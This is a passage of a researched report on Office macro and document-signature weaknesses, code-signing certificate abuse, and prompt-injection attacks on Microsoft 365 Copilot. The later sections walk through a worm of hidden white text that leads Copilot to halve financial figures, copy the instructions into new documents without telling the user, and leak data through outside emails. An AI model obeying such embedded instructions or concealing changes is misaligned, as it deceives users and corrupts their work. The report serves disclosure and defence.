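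It reported the flaw on 30 November 2020, and Microsoft fixed it the following April as CVE-2021-28449. Microsoft signed the XLL and added a check to Excel that stops signed code from loading an unsigned XLL, though a Windows registry setting can turn the check off. Correcting the add-in alone would not have been enough, because attackers could have kept using an old copy whose signature was still valid.

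### Four ways to steer signed code

Outflank then collected other signed files to see whether the Analysis ToolPak was an isolated case. Outflank's *So you think you can block Macros?* (2023) describes four coding patterns that an attacker could exploit.

| Pattern | What the signed code depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cell contents | Unsigned cells that influence what the macro does next | The Analysis ToolPak |
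| References to program libraries | A library file that the macro looks for in a folder an attacker may be able to influence | Excel's Solver add-in |
| Other documents | A second document, whose own macros start when the signed macro opens it | An Excel macro that opens a Word file for a mail merge |
| Missing libraries | A library that a signed XLL needs but that Windows does not normally include | Several signed XLLs from other publishers |

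Microsoft found the weakness in Solver while investigating Outflank's report. The signed macro looked for a library in the same folder as the workbook, so it would load a malicious library that arrived with the workbook. Other macros did not specify a folder, so Office looked for their libraries in the user's Documents folder. To exploit those macros, an attacker would have to persuade the user to save the files there.

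Reading a file path from a worksheet cell and opening another document are ordinary things for a macro to do. Keeping the path in a cell lets a programmer change it later without editing the code, and a mail merge has to open a Word document. The code becomes dangerous when someone else can choose the path or the document and Office still gives the result the publisher's privileges.

Outflank's examples come from its own research and tests, and it does not report criminals using these methods. The examples are better evidence that signed code can have this weakness than of how often attackers exploit it.

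### Checks that trusted status switches off

An attacker who can steer a trusted publisher's macro avoids other defences besides the internet block. According to Outflank, the macro runs even if the company has set Office to disable macros without notification. By default, Office also exempts it from AMSI, a Windows interface that lets programs have antivirus software scan their content.

Office makes these exceptions because it treats the macro as already approved. If a company trusts a publisher, further warnings would interrupt work, and a malware scan could block a legitimate tool by mistake. But the scan might also detect the malicious result of an attack that left the signature intact.

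Companies had practical reasons to rely on trusted publishers. Outflank explains that Office's setting to disable all macros "except digitally signed macros" still showed the notification bar for a macro that an attacker had signed with a homemade certificate. A company could hide the bar, but Excel add-ins triggered a separate prompt. Outflank found no way to remove that prompt except to block all add-in files, including legitimate signed ones.

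Outflank recommends keeping the list of trusted publishers as short as possible and reviewing code for security weaknesses before signing it. It also advises companies to re-examine what they have already signed and to plan for replacing the certificate if they find a vulnerable file. It calls "blindly signing" all of a company's old macros a bad strategy that may help attackers, because signed macros bypass many of Office's other checks.

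### Signatures on whole documents

Office users can also sign an entire document, such as a contract, to show that nobody has changed it. *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023) examines these signatures, which are structured differently from macro signatures.

A modern Word document is a ZIP package of smaller files. One contains the main text, others contain fonts, styles or comments, and a relationship file lists the files that belong to the document. A signature covers the main text and the files listed when the author signs. It protects the existing entries in the relationship file but not the file as a whole, so an attacker can add an entry without invalidating the signature. The file format's standard deliberately permits this so that some content can change after signing.

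Word displayed content from unsigned parts of a signed document. For example, the researchers found that a file meant to hold commenters' names could contain text and pictures that Word would put on the page. They created several hundred test documents and developed five types of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | A signed document | Adds an unsigned file whose text or pictures cover the original page |
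| Content masking | A trusted person who will sign a harmless-looking document | Adds fonts or styles afterwards that change how the text appears |
| Legacy wrapping | A trusted person who will sign a document in the older .doc format | Transfers the signature to a newer document with different content |
| Universal signature forgery | A genuine signature in XML format from another source, such as a login token | Presents it as the signature on any document the attacker chooses |
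| Malicious repair | A signed document | Adds other content so that Office offers to repair the file, then displays that content |

Content injection, content masking and legacy wrapping are possible because the standard allows partial signatures, so a program can comply with the standard and still be vulnerable. Universal signature forgery and malicious repair exploit mistakes or features in Office itself.

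Universal signature forgery worked because Office did not verify that a document's signature covered the list of its files' hashes. Office compared the files with the list and verified that a trusted person had produced the signature. An attacker could therefore write a new document with a matching list and attach a genuine signature that covered something else.

The other attacks had limits. In content injection, the original text remained under the new text, where readers could find it by copying the whole document. After a malicious repair, the signature became invalid once the user saved the document.

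### Products tested and vendors' responses

The researchers tested five Windows versions of Microsoft Office, from 2013 to 2021 and the subscription version. All were vulnerable to all five attacks, though malicious repair required the user to accept a repair prompt. In universal signature forgery, Office displayed the same information as it does for an ordinary valid signature. In the other attacks, Office also reported a valid signature. A detailed view described the signature as partial but didn't show which parts of the document it covered.

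Office for Mac did not check document signatures, so an attacker could edit the text of a signed document. The three versions tested showed the user a message that a signature protected the document even if the signature file was empty.

OnlyOffice, a competing program, was vulnerable to content injection, legacy wrapping and malicious repair on Windows, macOS and Linux, and partly vulnerable to content masking. It resisted universal signature forgery because it checked that the signature covered the list of hashes. LibreOffice and Collabora Office warn about partial signatures, so they displayed a warning even for genuine signed Word documents. The researchers excluded both programs because neither displayed a fully valid signature that an attack could imitate.

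Microsoft acknowledged the flaws and paid the researchers a reward, but decided the flaws did not need immediate attention. OnlyOffice had not replied by October 2022. The researchers also informed the committee responsible for the standard.

By June 2023 Microsoft had fixed four of the five attacks in the retail version of Office 2021, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office application*. The fifth and most powerful, universal signature forgery, still worked. Microsoft had fixed none of the five in the long-term version of Office 2021, which many organisations choose because it changes less often.

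Simon Rohlmann, one of the researchers, called the signatures "practically worthless". In 2022 that was fair when the attacker knew these methods, though Office for Windows still detected direct changes to the signed text. Rohlmann could not estimate how many people relied on the signatures. The fixes in the retail version suggest that Microsoft could make Office safer without waiting for a new standard.

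### OpenDocument signatures

The Bochum team recommended that the Office standard require a signature to cover the relationship files in full. The stricter OpenDocument standard, which LibreOffice and several governments use, already requires a document signature to cover every file in the package except the signature file and an optional folder for external data.

This rule stopped attackers from adding unsigned content the way they could in Word documents. Most programs treated an OpenDocument file with an unlisted addition as damaged. But Rohlmann, Mainka and colleagues (2022), in *Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing*, still falsified signed content in 17 of the 18 applications they tested, counting Windows, macOS and Linux versions of the same program separately.

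Most of these failures came from the way programs checked signatures. In the most widespread content attack, the researchers put two certificates in the signature file, the attacker's and a trusted person's. The program verified the signature with the attacker's certificate but used the trusted person's certificate to decide whether to trust the signer. Both checks succeeded, and the attack worked in 16 applications.

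The same method ran malicious macros in all 12 applications that could run macros in OpenDocument files. By default, OpenOffice and LibreOffice ran macros only if they had a trusted signature or were in a trusted folder, similar to Word 2000's High setting. This strict default did not help because the program identified the wrong signer.

Three Windows programs trusted any certificate unless a check failed, so they also trusted a malformed certificate that interrupted the check. Microsoft Office resisted this attack and the one with two certificates, but it was the only program that accepted a signature on a document's macros as a signature on the whole document. An attacker could also change the displayed signing time in 16 applications, even to 66/66/6666.

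LibreOffice, OpenOffice and other developers fixed their programs, and Microsoft announced a patch. They didn't need to change the file format because the standard already required the signature to cover the content. The OpenDocument case supports requiring complete coverage, but also shows that it achieves little when a program checks the signature incorrectly.

### Complete signatures and unsigned input

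Stronger signatures could close the gaps that NVISO and the Bochum researchers found. Office could include the compiled copy in the macro's hash, or always compile the macro from its signed source. A document signature could cover the whole package, and Office could verify that the signature it checks belongs to that package. An attacker's changes would then either have no effect or invalidate the signature.

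The same approach would not solve the problem with signed add-ins. Microsoft could have prevented an attacker from editing the cells of the Analysis ToolPak by including them in its signature, but the macro would still have looked for an XLL in its own folder. A macro is useful because it works with data its author has never seen. An expense macro, for example, has to read next month's forms, which nobody can sign in advance.

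Pictures in signed Word documents have a similar problem. Rohlmann and colleagues found that a document could contain a picture's web address instead of the picture itself, which Office then downloaded each time someone opened the document. The signature covered the address, not the picture, so it remained valid when the website's owner replaced the picture.

Signed code that handles unsigned input needs protection beyond its signature. The code can check the input before using it, or the surrounding software can limit what the code may do with it. Microsoft chose the second method when it stopped signed macros from loading unsigned XLLs.

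A finance department's signed payment procedure could have the same weakness as Excel's Analysis ToolPak. If the procedure tells an agent to use the bank details in a shared spreadsheet, the signature covers that instruction but not the spreadsheet. Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can then redirect a payment, even though the agent follows the procedure exactly.

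## Trusted-publisher lists and the abuse of code-signing certificates

Office runs a trusted publisher's macros without asking the user, so a company has to be careful about which certificates it puts on its list. It can keep the list short and prevent employees from adding to it. Many criminals have obtained valid code-signing certificates, and a closed list excludes any certificate the company has not chosen. But anyone who controls a listed key can sign macros that Office will run without asking the user.

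### Running a publisher list

Suppose a company's finance department uses an expense workbook with a macro, and the company wants Office to run that macro but block unsigned ones. Guidance from Microsoft and the Australian government suggests the following procedure.

1. Someone other than the macro's author reviews the code. ASD's *Microsoft Office macro security*, advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, gives reviewers three questions. They should ask whether the business needs the macro, whether a trusted party wrote or supplied it, and whether it shows signs of malicious code.
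2. The company signs the approved macro with the private key for its code-signing certificate.
3. An administrator adds the certificate, which contains only the public key, to the Trusted Publishers list on employees' computers. Microsoft explains how to do this with Group Policy, a Windows system for applying settings to many computers at once. Companies that don't use Group Policy can run a command-line program instead.
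4. The administrator sets Office to disable all macros except digitally signed ones, and ticks a further box, "Require macros to be signed by a trusted publisher".
5. The administrator makes Office ignore publishers that appear only in an employee's personal list. Employees then cannot add a publisher unless they have administrator rights on the computer.

The box in step 4 is important but easy to overlook. Outflank found that the notification bar still appeared for macros with homemade signatures even after a company had set up a publisher list. Ticking the box requires a listed signer, which should prevent this. In Excel, these settings also block the older Excel 4.0 macros.

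ASD also recommends that companies relying on publisher lists turn off trusted documents, and turn off Trusted Locations unless they use and secure them, because both features let macros run without a signature. It advises these companies to accept only V3 signatures and remove employees' access to the Windows tools for managing certificates. It recommends scanning running macros for malware in all documents, including those from trusted publishers, which are otherwise exempt.

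Microsoft warns that if the company puts a certificate on its trusted-publisher list for the expense workbook, Office will also run every other macro validly signed with that certificate. Microsoft adds that the list applies across Windows and can affect software other than Office. An administrator who lists a vendor because of one spreadsheet may therefore be trusting the vendor more than the spreadsheet requires.

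### One certificate or any authority

Windows uses a much broader rule for programs, accepting a signature if the signer's certificate comes from any public authority it trusts. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signed malicious programs by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, notes that every authority can issue a certificate for any publisher. A careless authority in one country can therefore affect Windows users everywhere. There is no official list of code-signing certificates or of the organisations that can issue them.

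Each entry on a company's trusted-publisher list is a specific certificate, so another certificate with the same name does not match. In 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. A user who relied on the name in a security prompt could have been deceived, but a company that had listed only Microsoft's genuine certificate would not have trusted the two issued to the impostor.

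The difference determines what an attacker needs.

| Rule for accepting a macro | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Any signature, if the user agrees | A homemade certificate and a user who clicks |
| Any certificate from a public authority | A certificate obtained under a real, stolen or invented identity, a key stolen from any publisher, or money for a signing service |
| Only listed certificates | A listed publisher's private key, a way to get that publisher to sign, or an already signed macro that the attacker can exploit |

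The payment agent from the earlier example would also need the narrowest rule, under which its software accepts only procedures signed with the finance department's own certificate. Judging from how certificates work, if the software accepted any valid signature made with a certificate from a public authority, a criminal could register a company with a name like the employer's, obtain a certificate and sign a false procedure.

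### The Australian comparison of macro policies

ASD's guidance compares six ways to manage macros.

| Policy | Security benefit | Business friction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable all macros | Very high | High | Low |
| Enable macros signed by trusted publishers | High | Medium | High |
| Enable macros in Trusted Locations | High | High | High |
| Let users decide, with additional security measures | Medium | Medium | Medium |
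| Let users decide, with no additional measures | Low | Low | None |
| Enable all macros | None | None | Low |

These ratings are the agency's judgement, and the guidance includes no measurements to support them. They do fit the history of Office, where letting users decide was the easiest policy to introduce and the one that Dridex and Emotet exploited.

ASD recommends disabling macros for users without a demonstrated need for them, and prefers trusted publishers to Trusted Locations for the rest. A signature stays with a workbook when an employee saves it to another folder, whereas a macro that depends on a Trusted Location stops working when the file is moved out of it. ASD's model configuration, *Microsoft Office macro hardening*, uses trusted publishers as the secure option with the least impact on business. Microsoft also recommends them over Trusted Locations in its guide to the Australian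 rules.

The agency also surveys government bodies on how well they follow its advice, using maturity levels from 0 to 3. According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 81% of them reached level 2 or higher in the financial year 2024–25 for restricting macros. The figure was 68% a year earlier and 64% the year before that. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* notes that this was the best result of the eight security measures surveyed. Only 22% reached level 2 on all eight.

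Of the 194 bodies, 180 took part in the survey, but they reported on themselves. The survey also didn't measure how many use a publisher list. Microsoft's guide, which recommends trusted publishers, is aimed at level 3, so a body could probably reach level 2 without such a list. The 81% figure is good evidence that Australian agencies restrict macros, but it doesn't measure how many have managed to sign them, which is harder.

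### Signed malware

Research on certificate misuse mostly concerns Windows programs, and the figures below do not include macros. They are still relevant to a trusted-publisher list, because a certificate that an attacker has used to sign a program may work equally well for signing a macro.

Kim and colleagues began with more than a million malicious files that carried signatures. They identified 72 certificates whose private keys attackers had probably compromised and confirmed the misuse with eight of the publishers, five of which had not known about it. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 certificates to criminals impersonating legitimate companies. In most cases, a malware family used only one certificate, which the researchers took as a sign that its developers controlled the certificate and were not paying someone else to sign.

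Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, studied 3.2 million signed malicious programs collected up to 2024. Of these, 1.33 million were malware and the rest were less harmful unwanted software, such as adware. About 1.09 million of the malware files had invalid signatures, which Windows does not accept. Attackers had probably copied many of these signatures from other software. But 228,206 malware files were signed with a total of 11,797 certificates from public certificate authorities.

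The researchers could not determine how attackers had obtained 11,261 of those certificates. They attributed the rest to stolen keys (238), stolen identities (184) and invented identities (114). They relied largely on the reasons certificate authorities gave for revoking certificates, and authorities often give none, so the proportions may be quite different among the unexplained cases.

Attackers also apply repeatedly with small changes to a name. Zhao and colleagues found a certificate for "STELLAR PC SOLUTlONS" in which a lowercase L replaced the capital I. Other applicants inserted invisible characters. In one case, the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, then issued the same attacker 16 more under fake identities. A person reading the publisher's name in a warning would be unlikely to notice such tricks.

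Stolen keys can be harder to notice because the real publisher often keeps using them. In 78% of these cases, the certificate continued to appear on harmless software after the theft. Malware signed with stolen keys first appeared on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. If a company had such a publisher on its trusted-publisher list, the attacker could have had about two months before anyone submitted the malware for scanning.

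### Microsoft's three-day certificates

Microsoft's Artifact Signing service, originally called Trusted Signing, issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. In 2025 security researchers found criminals using it to sign malware. SC Media's *Malware code-signed using Microsoft Trusted Signing service* names campaigns that spread Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. A researcher known as Squiblydoo thought criminals had switched to the service for convenience after unclear changes to extended-validation certificates, which require stricter checks on applicants. Microsoft was monitoring for abuse, according to TechRadar's *Key trusted Microsoft platform exploited to enable malware, experts warn*.

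Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that had sold malware signing to others since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded a malicious file to the group's website and received it back with a valid signature. From February 2026, they could do the same on virtual machines that the group had set up. The group's order form listed prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue.

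Artifact Signing requires applicants to prove their identity. Microsoft believes the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group created more than a thousand certificates through hundreds of Azure accounts. One of the group's customers signed a fake installer for Microsoft Teams and bought advertisements that sent people searching for Teams to a fraudulent download page. The installer gave the attackers remote access to the computer, and in some cases they then deployed Rhysida ransomware. Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates and disrupted the group's service in May 2026.

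Zhao and colleagues found that Microsoft's share of misused certificates was lower than its share of harmless signed software, and suggested that Microsoft might have been highly effective in preventing abuse. Their data ended in 2024, before Fox Tempest's first known activity, so the finding was out of date by the time they published it.

Stricter identity checks have not stopped criminals from signing malware either. Security Buzz's *Signed And Trusted But Still Dangerous* reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's Defender Experts identified campaigns that used fake meeting invitations and PDFs to lead people to supposed software updates. The malware was disguised as workplace software such as Teams, Zoom or Adobe Reader. Neowin's *New phishing scam uses legit software to hijack computers* reports that the attackers had signed it with an extended-validation certificate.

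### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

A timestamped signature can remain valid after the certificate expires, and Techzine notes that this applied to the malware signed through Microsoft's service. The three-day lifetime of each certificate limited how long Fox Tempest could use it to sign new files, but its customers could continue to distribute the files they already had.

To invalidate such a file, the authority has to revoke the certificate and set the date the revocation takes effect. Signatures timestamped before that date remain valid. Suppose a thief copies a publisher's key and signs malware on 10 May, and the publisher discovers the theft on 1 July. If the authority dates the revocation 1 July, the malware's signature remains valid. The authority has to backdate the revocation to the first misuse or earlier, but this also invalidates the publisher's own software signed after that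 date. Some authorities backdate to the day they issued the certificate, which invalidates everything signed with it.

Certificate authorities often set the wrong revocation date or don't revoke the certificate at all. Zhao and colleagues found that only 17.56% of the certificates from public authorities used to sign malware had been revoked. Among 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped signatures, 322 had a revocation date that was too late, so the signatures on 2,792 malicious files remained valid. In their tests, 91,346 malware files still passed Microsoft's verification tool, about 40% of those signed with certificates from public authorities.

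Some certificates can no longer be revoked because the issuing authority had to destroy the key it used to sign revocation lists. Some rules require this when the key's own certificate expires. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the misused certificates still unrevoked met the conditions. One major authority confirmed that this was why it could not revoke a certificate they had reported.

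Even a correct revocation works only if it reaches the user's computer. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found failures in distributing revocation information that led computers to keep trusting revoked certificates.

A company with its own publisher list can also remove a compromised certificate from the list on its computers without waiting for the certificate authority to revoke it. Because Microsoft requires the certificate to be on the device, Office will then no longer treat the signer as trusted. The signer's legitimate macros will also stop running until the company gets them signed with a new certificate. The company can only respond this way once it learns that an unauthorized person has the key.

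### Maliciously signed macros

Much less is known about criminals signing macros. *An autograph from the Dridex gang* (Stevens, 2018) documents one clear case. A malicious email contained a PDF with a link to a Word document, whose macro downloaded a program. The criminals had signed the macro and the program with the same certificate, and the program's signature was valid and timestamped. The certificate was only about a week old when they signed the program, which reached VirusTotal 75 minutes later. Stevens had also seen a couple of other malicious Word documents signed with the certificate.

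Stevens thought users at a company whose Office settings trusted signed macros would have seen no macro warning. The document would still have opened in Protected View because it came from the internet, so the macro would not have run immediately. A company that required signers to be on a list would have been better protected, since it would have had no reason to list this certificate. The signature could help the Dridex group only where a company accepted unknown signers or a user could be persuaded to accept one.

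*Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' methods, reports that the criminal group FIN7 also signed its phishing documents, but does not specify whether the signatures were on macros. It also reports that FIN7 had legally bought certificates for signing its malware, so the group did not necessarily need to steal a key.

These cases show that criminals have signed malicious documents, but not how often. Before 2022 most criminals had little reason to sign their macros, because an unsigned macro ran after one or two clicks. Since then, Office has by default treated a macro from the internet as unsigned if its signer is not on the trusted-publisher list, so an ordinary certificate does not get it past the block. Signed malicious macros may therefore have remained rare throughout, but confirming this would require a study comparable to that of Zhao and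 colleagues.

### What a closed list costs

The evidence from signed programs strongly favours a closed list of trusted publishers over accepting any public authority's certificate. Most of the 11,797 certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware probably belonged to publishers that no ordinary company would have listed. Fox Tempest could create a thousand more certificates without affecting a company that accepts only its own certificate for macros. Such a company does not rely on public authorities to check strangers' identities properly, because it does not trust strangers' certificates at all.

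A listed publisher's stolen key is far more dangerous because the attacker can sign any macro, and Office will run it without a prompt on every computer that lists the certificate. ASD therefore advises that companies ideally list only signing certificates they control. A company that uses a vendor's workbook could review the macro and sign it again with its own key, but it would have to repeat this for every update.

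A publisher that keeps all its signing keys in-house can still unknowingly sign malware. Kim and colleagues studied malware that infected software developers' computers and inserted malicious code into the programs they built and signed. From 180 developers' computers, variants of this malware could reach 93,016 other computers. In the SolarWinds attack, recorded by MITRE ATT&CK, a hacking group got its malware into the company's build process, and SolarWinds signed it. In both cases the publisher used its own key. A reviewer could catch such an insertion only by examining the final code just before signing, on a computer the attacker had not compromised.

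A trusted-publisher list also needs ongoing maintenance. Someone has to review and sign each corrected macro, and ASD recommends training reviewers in VBA so they can recognise malicious code. When a publisher renews its certificate, usually every year, an administrator has to distribute the new one. The old certificate has to stay on the list until employees no longer need the macros signed with it or someone re-signs them.

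The work and the risk both depend on how many people need macros. In Dormann's example, only ten finance staff in an organisation of 10,000 needed them. An administrator could install the finance certificate on those ten computers and disable macros on the rest, so a thief with the finance key could reach only ten people through Office. If every department has its own signer and the company installs all their certificates on every computer, a thief with any one of the keys could run a macro anywhere in the company.

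## Hidden instructions in Word documents read by Microsoft 365 Copilot

Office uses signatures, origin marks and publisher lists to decide whether a macro may run, but these checks don't apply to an attack that needs no code. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Office, reads the text of existing files when it drafts or edits a Word document. On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed in *Context Collapse, Part 3* that hidden text in one of those files could make Copilot falsify the new document and copy the hidden text into it. Anyone who later used the new document with Copilot could trigger the attack again.

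### How the instructions spread

In Måløy's example, an employee preparing a financial report downloads a market analysis from a trusted website and gives it to Copilot as source material. The employee doesn't know that an attacker has compromised the site.

1. The market analysis contains instructions in white text on a white background, so the employee sees nothing unusual.
2. Word removes colour and font size before it sends the text to the language model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). The model therefore receives the hidden instructions as plain text, like the rest of the analysis.
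3. The model treats the instructions as part of the employee's request. In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in the report.
4. Copilot copies the full instructions into the report in white, eight-point text. It tells the employee about neither change.
5. The employee shares the report, and a colleague uses it as a source for another one. Copilot alters the second report too and adds the instructions again.

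Måløy phrased the instruction to copy and hide the text as a requirement for source tracking and readability, which a real user might ask for.

He also tested the last step without the original file. With only the infected first-quarter report attached, Copilot halved the figures in a second-quarter draft and appended the instructions. An investigator checking the second report's sources would have found only an internal company document.

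Work IQ, the part of Copilot that looks for relevant material, can choose a malicious file from the user's OneDrive even if the user didn't pick it. In one test, it found and used the malicious market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and few people will check that many. The attacker still has to get the file into the victim's OneDrive and make it look relevant to the task.

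An earlier AI worm, Morris II, spread between email assistants in a demonstration. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through ordinary documents in a widely used office suite. His disclosure doesn't report any use by criminals. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often Copilot would follow such instructions in everyday use.

### Two mitigations in 144 days

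Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact prompts, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. He had planned to wait 90 days before publishing, but after two extensions the period became 144 days.

Microsoft's first mitigation was a new version of the editing feature, "Edit with Copilot", which went live on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy confirmed that his original wording no longer worked, but the same day he succeeded with a different instruction, the one that manipulated financial figures, and Microsoft opened a second case.

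The second mitigation, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. Telepolis.pl's *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reported that he then offered Microsoft two more weeks and that a fix was in preparation. The attack still worked when he published. The Hacker News searched the public databases of software flaws at the time and found neither an entry for the Word attack nor a separate Microsoft advisory.

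Måløy disclosed the attack even though there was no fix, because companies cannot guard against a risk they do not know about. He explained the method but withheld the full wording of his instructions.

He thinks the mitigations failed because a model has to read an attacker's text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text may already have influenced the model. He says in iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* that moving the check to a separate detector wouldn't solve this, because the detector would have to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

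This argument applies to checks that depend on understanding the text. Ordinary software that doesn't understand it could probably still stop part of the attack, for example by removing white-on-white text before the model receives it. The attacker would then have to use visible text, perhaps deep in a long appendix, where a careful reader could at least find the instructions. Microsoft made a related point in a June post about AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News: "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary."

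For now, Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review every attached document before Copilot uses it, and check Copilot's output before sharing it. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a reviewer will not see white text on a white page without looking for it, and will notice halved figures only by comparing them with the originals. After the first copy, the infected document is also internal, so caution about outside documents no longer covers it.

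People who don't use Copilot can turn it off in Word's options, as Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) explains. The Australian government gives similar advice about macros.

### Comparison with a macro virus

Måløy's attack spreads in much the same way as the macro viruses of the 1990s, but Office's macro rules cannot interrupt it.

| Stage | Macro virus (Concept or Melissa) | Måløy's attack |
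|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's instructions are | In a macro, which is a separate object in the file | In the document's text, formatted so that readers don't see them |
| What starts the attack | A user opens the document with macros enabled | A user has Copilot draft or edit with the document as a source |
| What carries it out | Word runs the code as written | A language model interprets the text and may follow it |
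| What it can do | Anything VBA allows, such as changing security settings | In the demonstration, change the document that Copilot is writing |
| How it copies itself | The macro infects Word's default template, which infects other documents | Copilot writes the instructions into the new document |
| How it reaches other people | Users share files, or the macro emails them | Users share files and use them with Copilot again |

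Office stops a macro virus at the second stage by leaving the macro disabled. Måløy's document contains no macros, so blocking all macros, or only unsigned ones, does not protect a company against it.

The attacker also doesn't need a lure. The criminals behind Dridex and Emotet had to persuade people to click "Enable Content", which must have made some people suspicious. An employee who asks Copilot to write a report from several files is using the product as Microsoft intended.

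In other respects the attack is weaker than a macro virus. Melissa mailed itself to 50 addresses at a time, while Måløy's instructions spread only when somebody uses an infected file with Copilot. A macro also does the same thing every time it runs on a compatible version of Word, whereas a model update can make a particular wording fail. Microsoft's first mitigation made Måløy's original wording fail, but Måløy got around it just by rewording the instructions.

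The damage could also be harder to notice. Administrators could see the trouble Melissa caused on their mail servers, but a halved figure in a quarterly report looks like any other figure, and managers may act on it before anyone compares it with the accounts.

### A new document without the old origin

When the employee downloads the market analysis, the browser should attach the Mark of the Web to it. The employee then uses Copilot to write the report as a new file on a company computer. Based on how Windows assigns the mark, the report would not have one, even though it contains an outsider's instructions.

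A file can also lose its mark in ordinary handling, for instance on a USB stick, but it remains the same file, so a company that knows about the malicious document can search for identical copies. Such a search would miss the file Copilot creates, which contains the instructions but has a new name, a new author and mostly new content. If the employee signed the report, the valid signature would also cover the hidden instructions.

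Måløy argues that this break in the record makes the manipulation harder to trace. According to Telepolis.pl, he proposes that generated documents include metadata listing their sources and the changes the model made. An investigator could then trace the second-quarter report back to the first-quarter report, and from there to the market analysis, although the metadata would not prevent an infection.

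Copilot could also use such a record before it reads a file. Windows already follows a suitable rule for downloads, recording the less trusted of the two zones involved. If Copilot did the same, a new document would take the least trusted origin among its sources, so a report based on even one outside file would count as an outside file. But most business reports use something from outside, so employees would soon have the mark on nearly everything they wrote. They might then ignore it, as many Office users ignored macro warnings.

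### Filters for files and sender checks for email

It is unclear whether Copilot treats a file with the Mark of the Web differently from any other. Protected View still lets users read a file from the internet, as Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains, and the hidden instructions only have to be read to take effect. Protected View may not apply if Work IQ takes a file from OneDrive, because the user never opens the file in Word.

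Microsoft relies mainly on classifiers to check the contents of files. These programs estimate whether text is a prompt injection. Microsoft runs them at several layers of Copilot, but they may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether they detect the exact instructions he used. If a classifier finds a prompt injection in a SharePoint file, Microsoft records the file's name in its Defender security logs. For the second-quarter report, Microsoft would presumably log the name of the infected first-quarter report, not the market analysis.

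Microsoft has more controls for email, some of which depend on the sender. Måløy had earlier found that hidden instructions in outside emails could manipulate Copilot in Outlook. According to iTnews, he made it change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, and report a cyberattack that had not happened. Microsoft Security Response Center's advisory of 14 July, *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), told customers to turn on a feature that tags messages from external senders. Microsoft's software needs these tags to isolate the untrusted content before Copilot receives it.

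In July 2026, Microsoft also began previewing a filter that quarantines emails it identifies as prompt injection. The filter is part of the more expensive versions of Microsoft's email security service.

A stricter policy stops Copilot from using any outside email, though employees can still read it in their inbox. The policy compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. It is off by default, and Microsoft plans to release it fully in February 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) expects some organisations to object because their partners send them valuable information by email. It suggests applying the policy only to likely targets, such as executives.

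With this policy on, Copilot still uses files from SharePoint and OneDrive, which Microsoft describes as trusted internal sources. Copilot found Måløy's market analysis in OneDrive. If an employee saves an attachment from a blocked email to OneDrive, Copilot could presumably read it there.

These controls examine either the sender of an email or the wording of a text. As Microsoft describes them, none uses a document's digital signature. Signing all of a company's genuine reports would therefore not lead Copilot to prioritize them over the market analysis.

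### Instructions in outside email

Researchers at the security company Aim Security had found an example of the same weakness in 2025, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot in its text. When Copilot later read the email while answering an ordinary request, it could follow those instructions and send the attacker confidential data the employee had access to. The employee didn't have to click on anything. servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, an entry in a personal catalogue of flaws, notes that the attack needed no macro or other code. The email had visibly come from outside the organisation, but Copilot still processed it together with the employee's own request.

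The same team, now at Cato AI Labs, published three similar attacks under the name ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's prompt-injection protections failed to stop them. Each attack began with an outside email but used a different route to get the data out:

- Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing then requested that address from the attacker's server.
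- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a malicious address, which Microsoft's own background systems then visited.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, from a test environment that was supposed to have no such connection.

Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making that complaint, but the repeated failures support it.

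Closing these routes makes it harder to steal data even when Copilot follows an attacker's instructions. It would not have stopped Måløy's attack on the financial report, because the false figures never have to leave the company.

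## Proposals and products that authenticate instructions to AI agents

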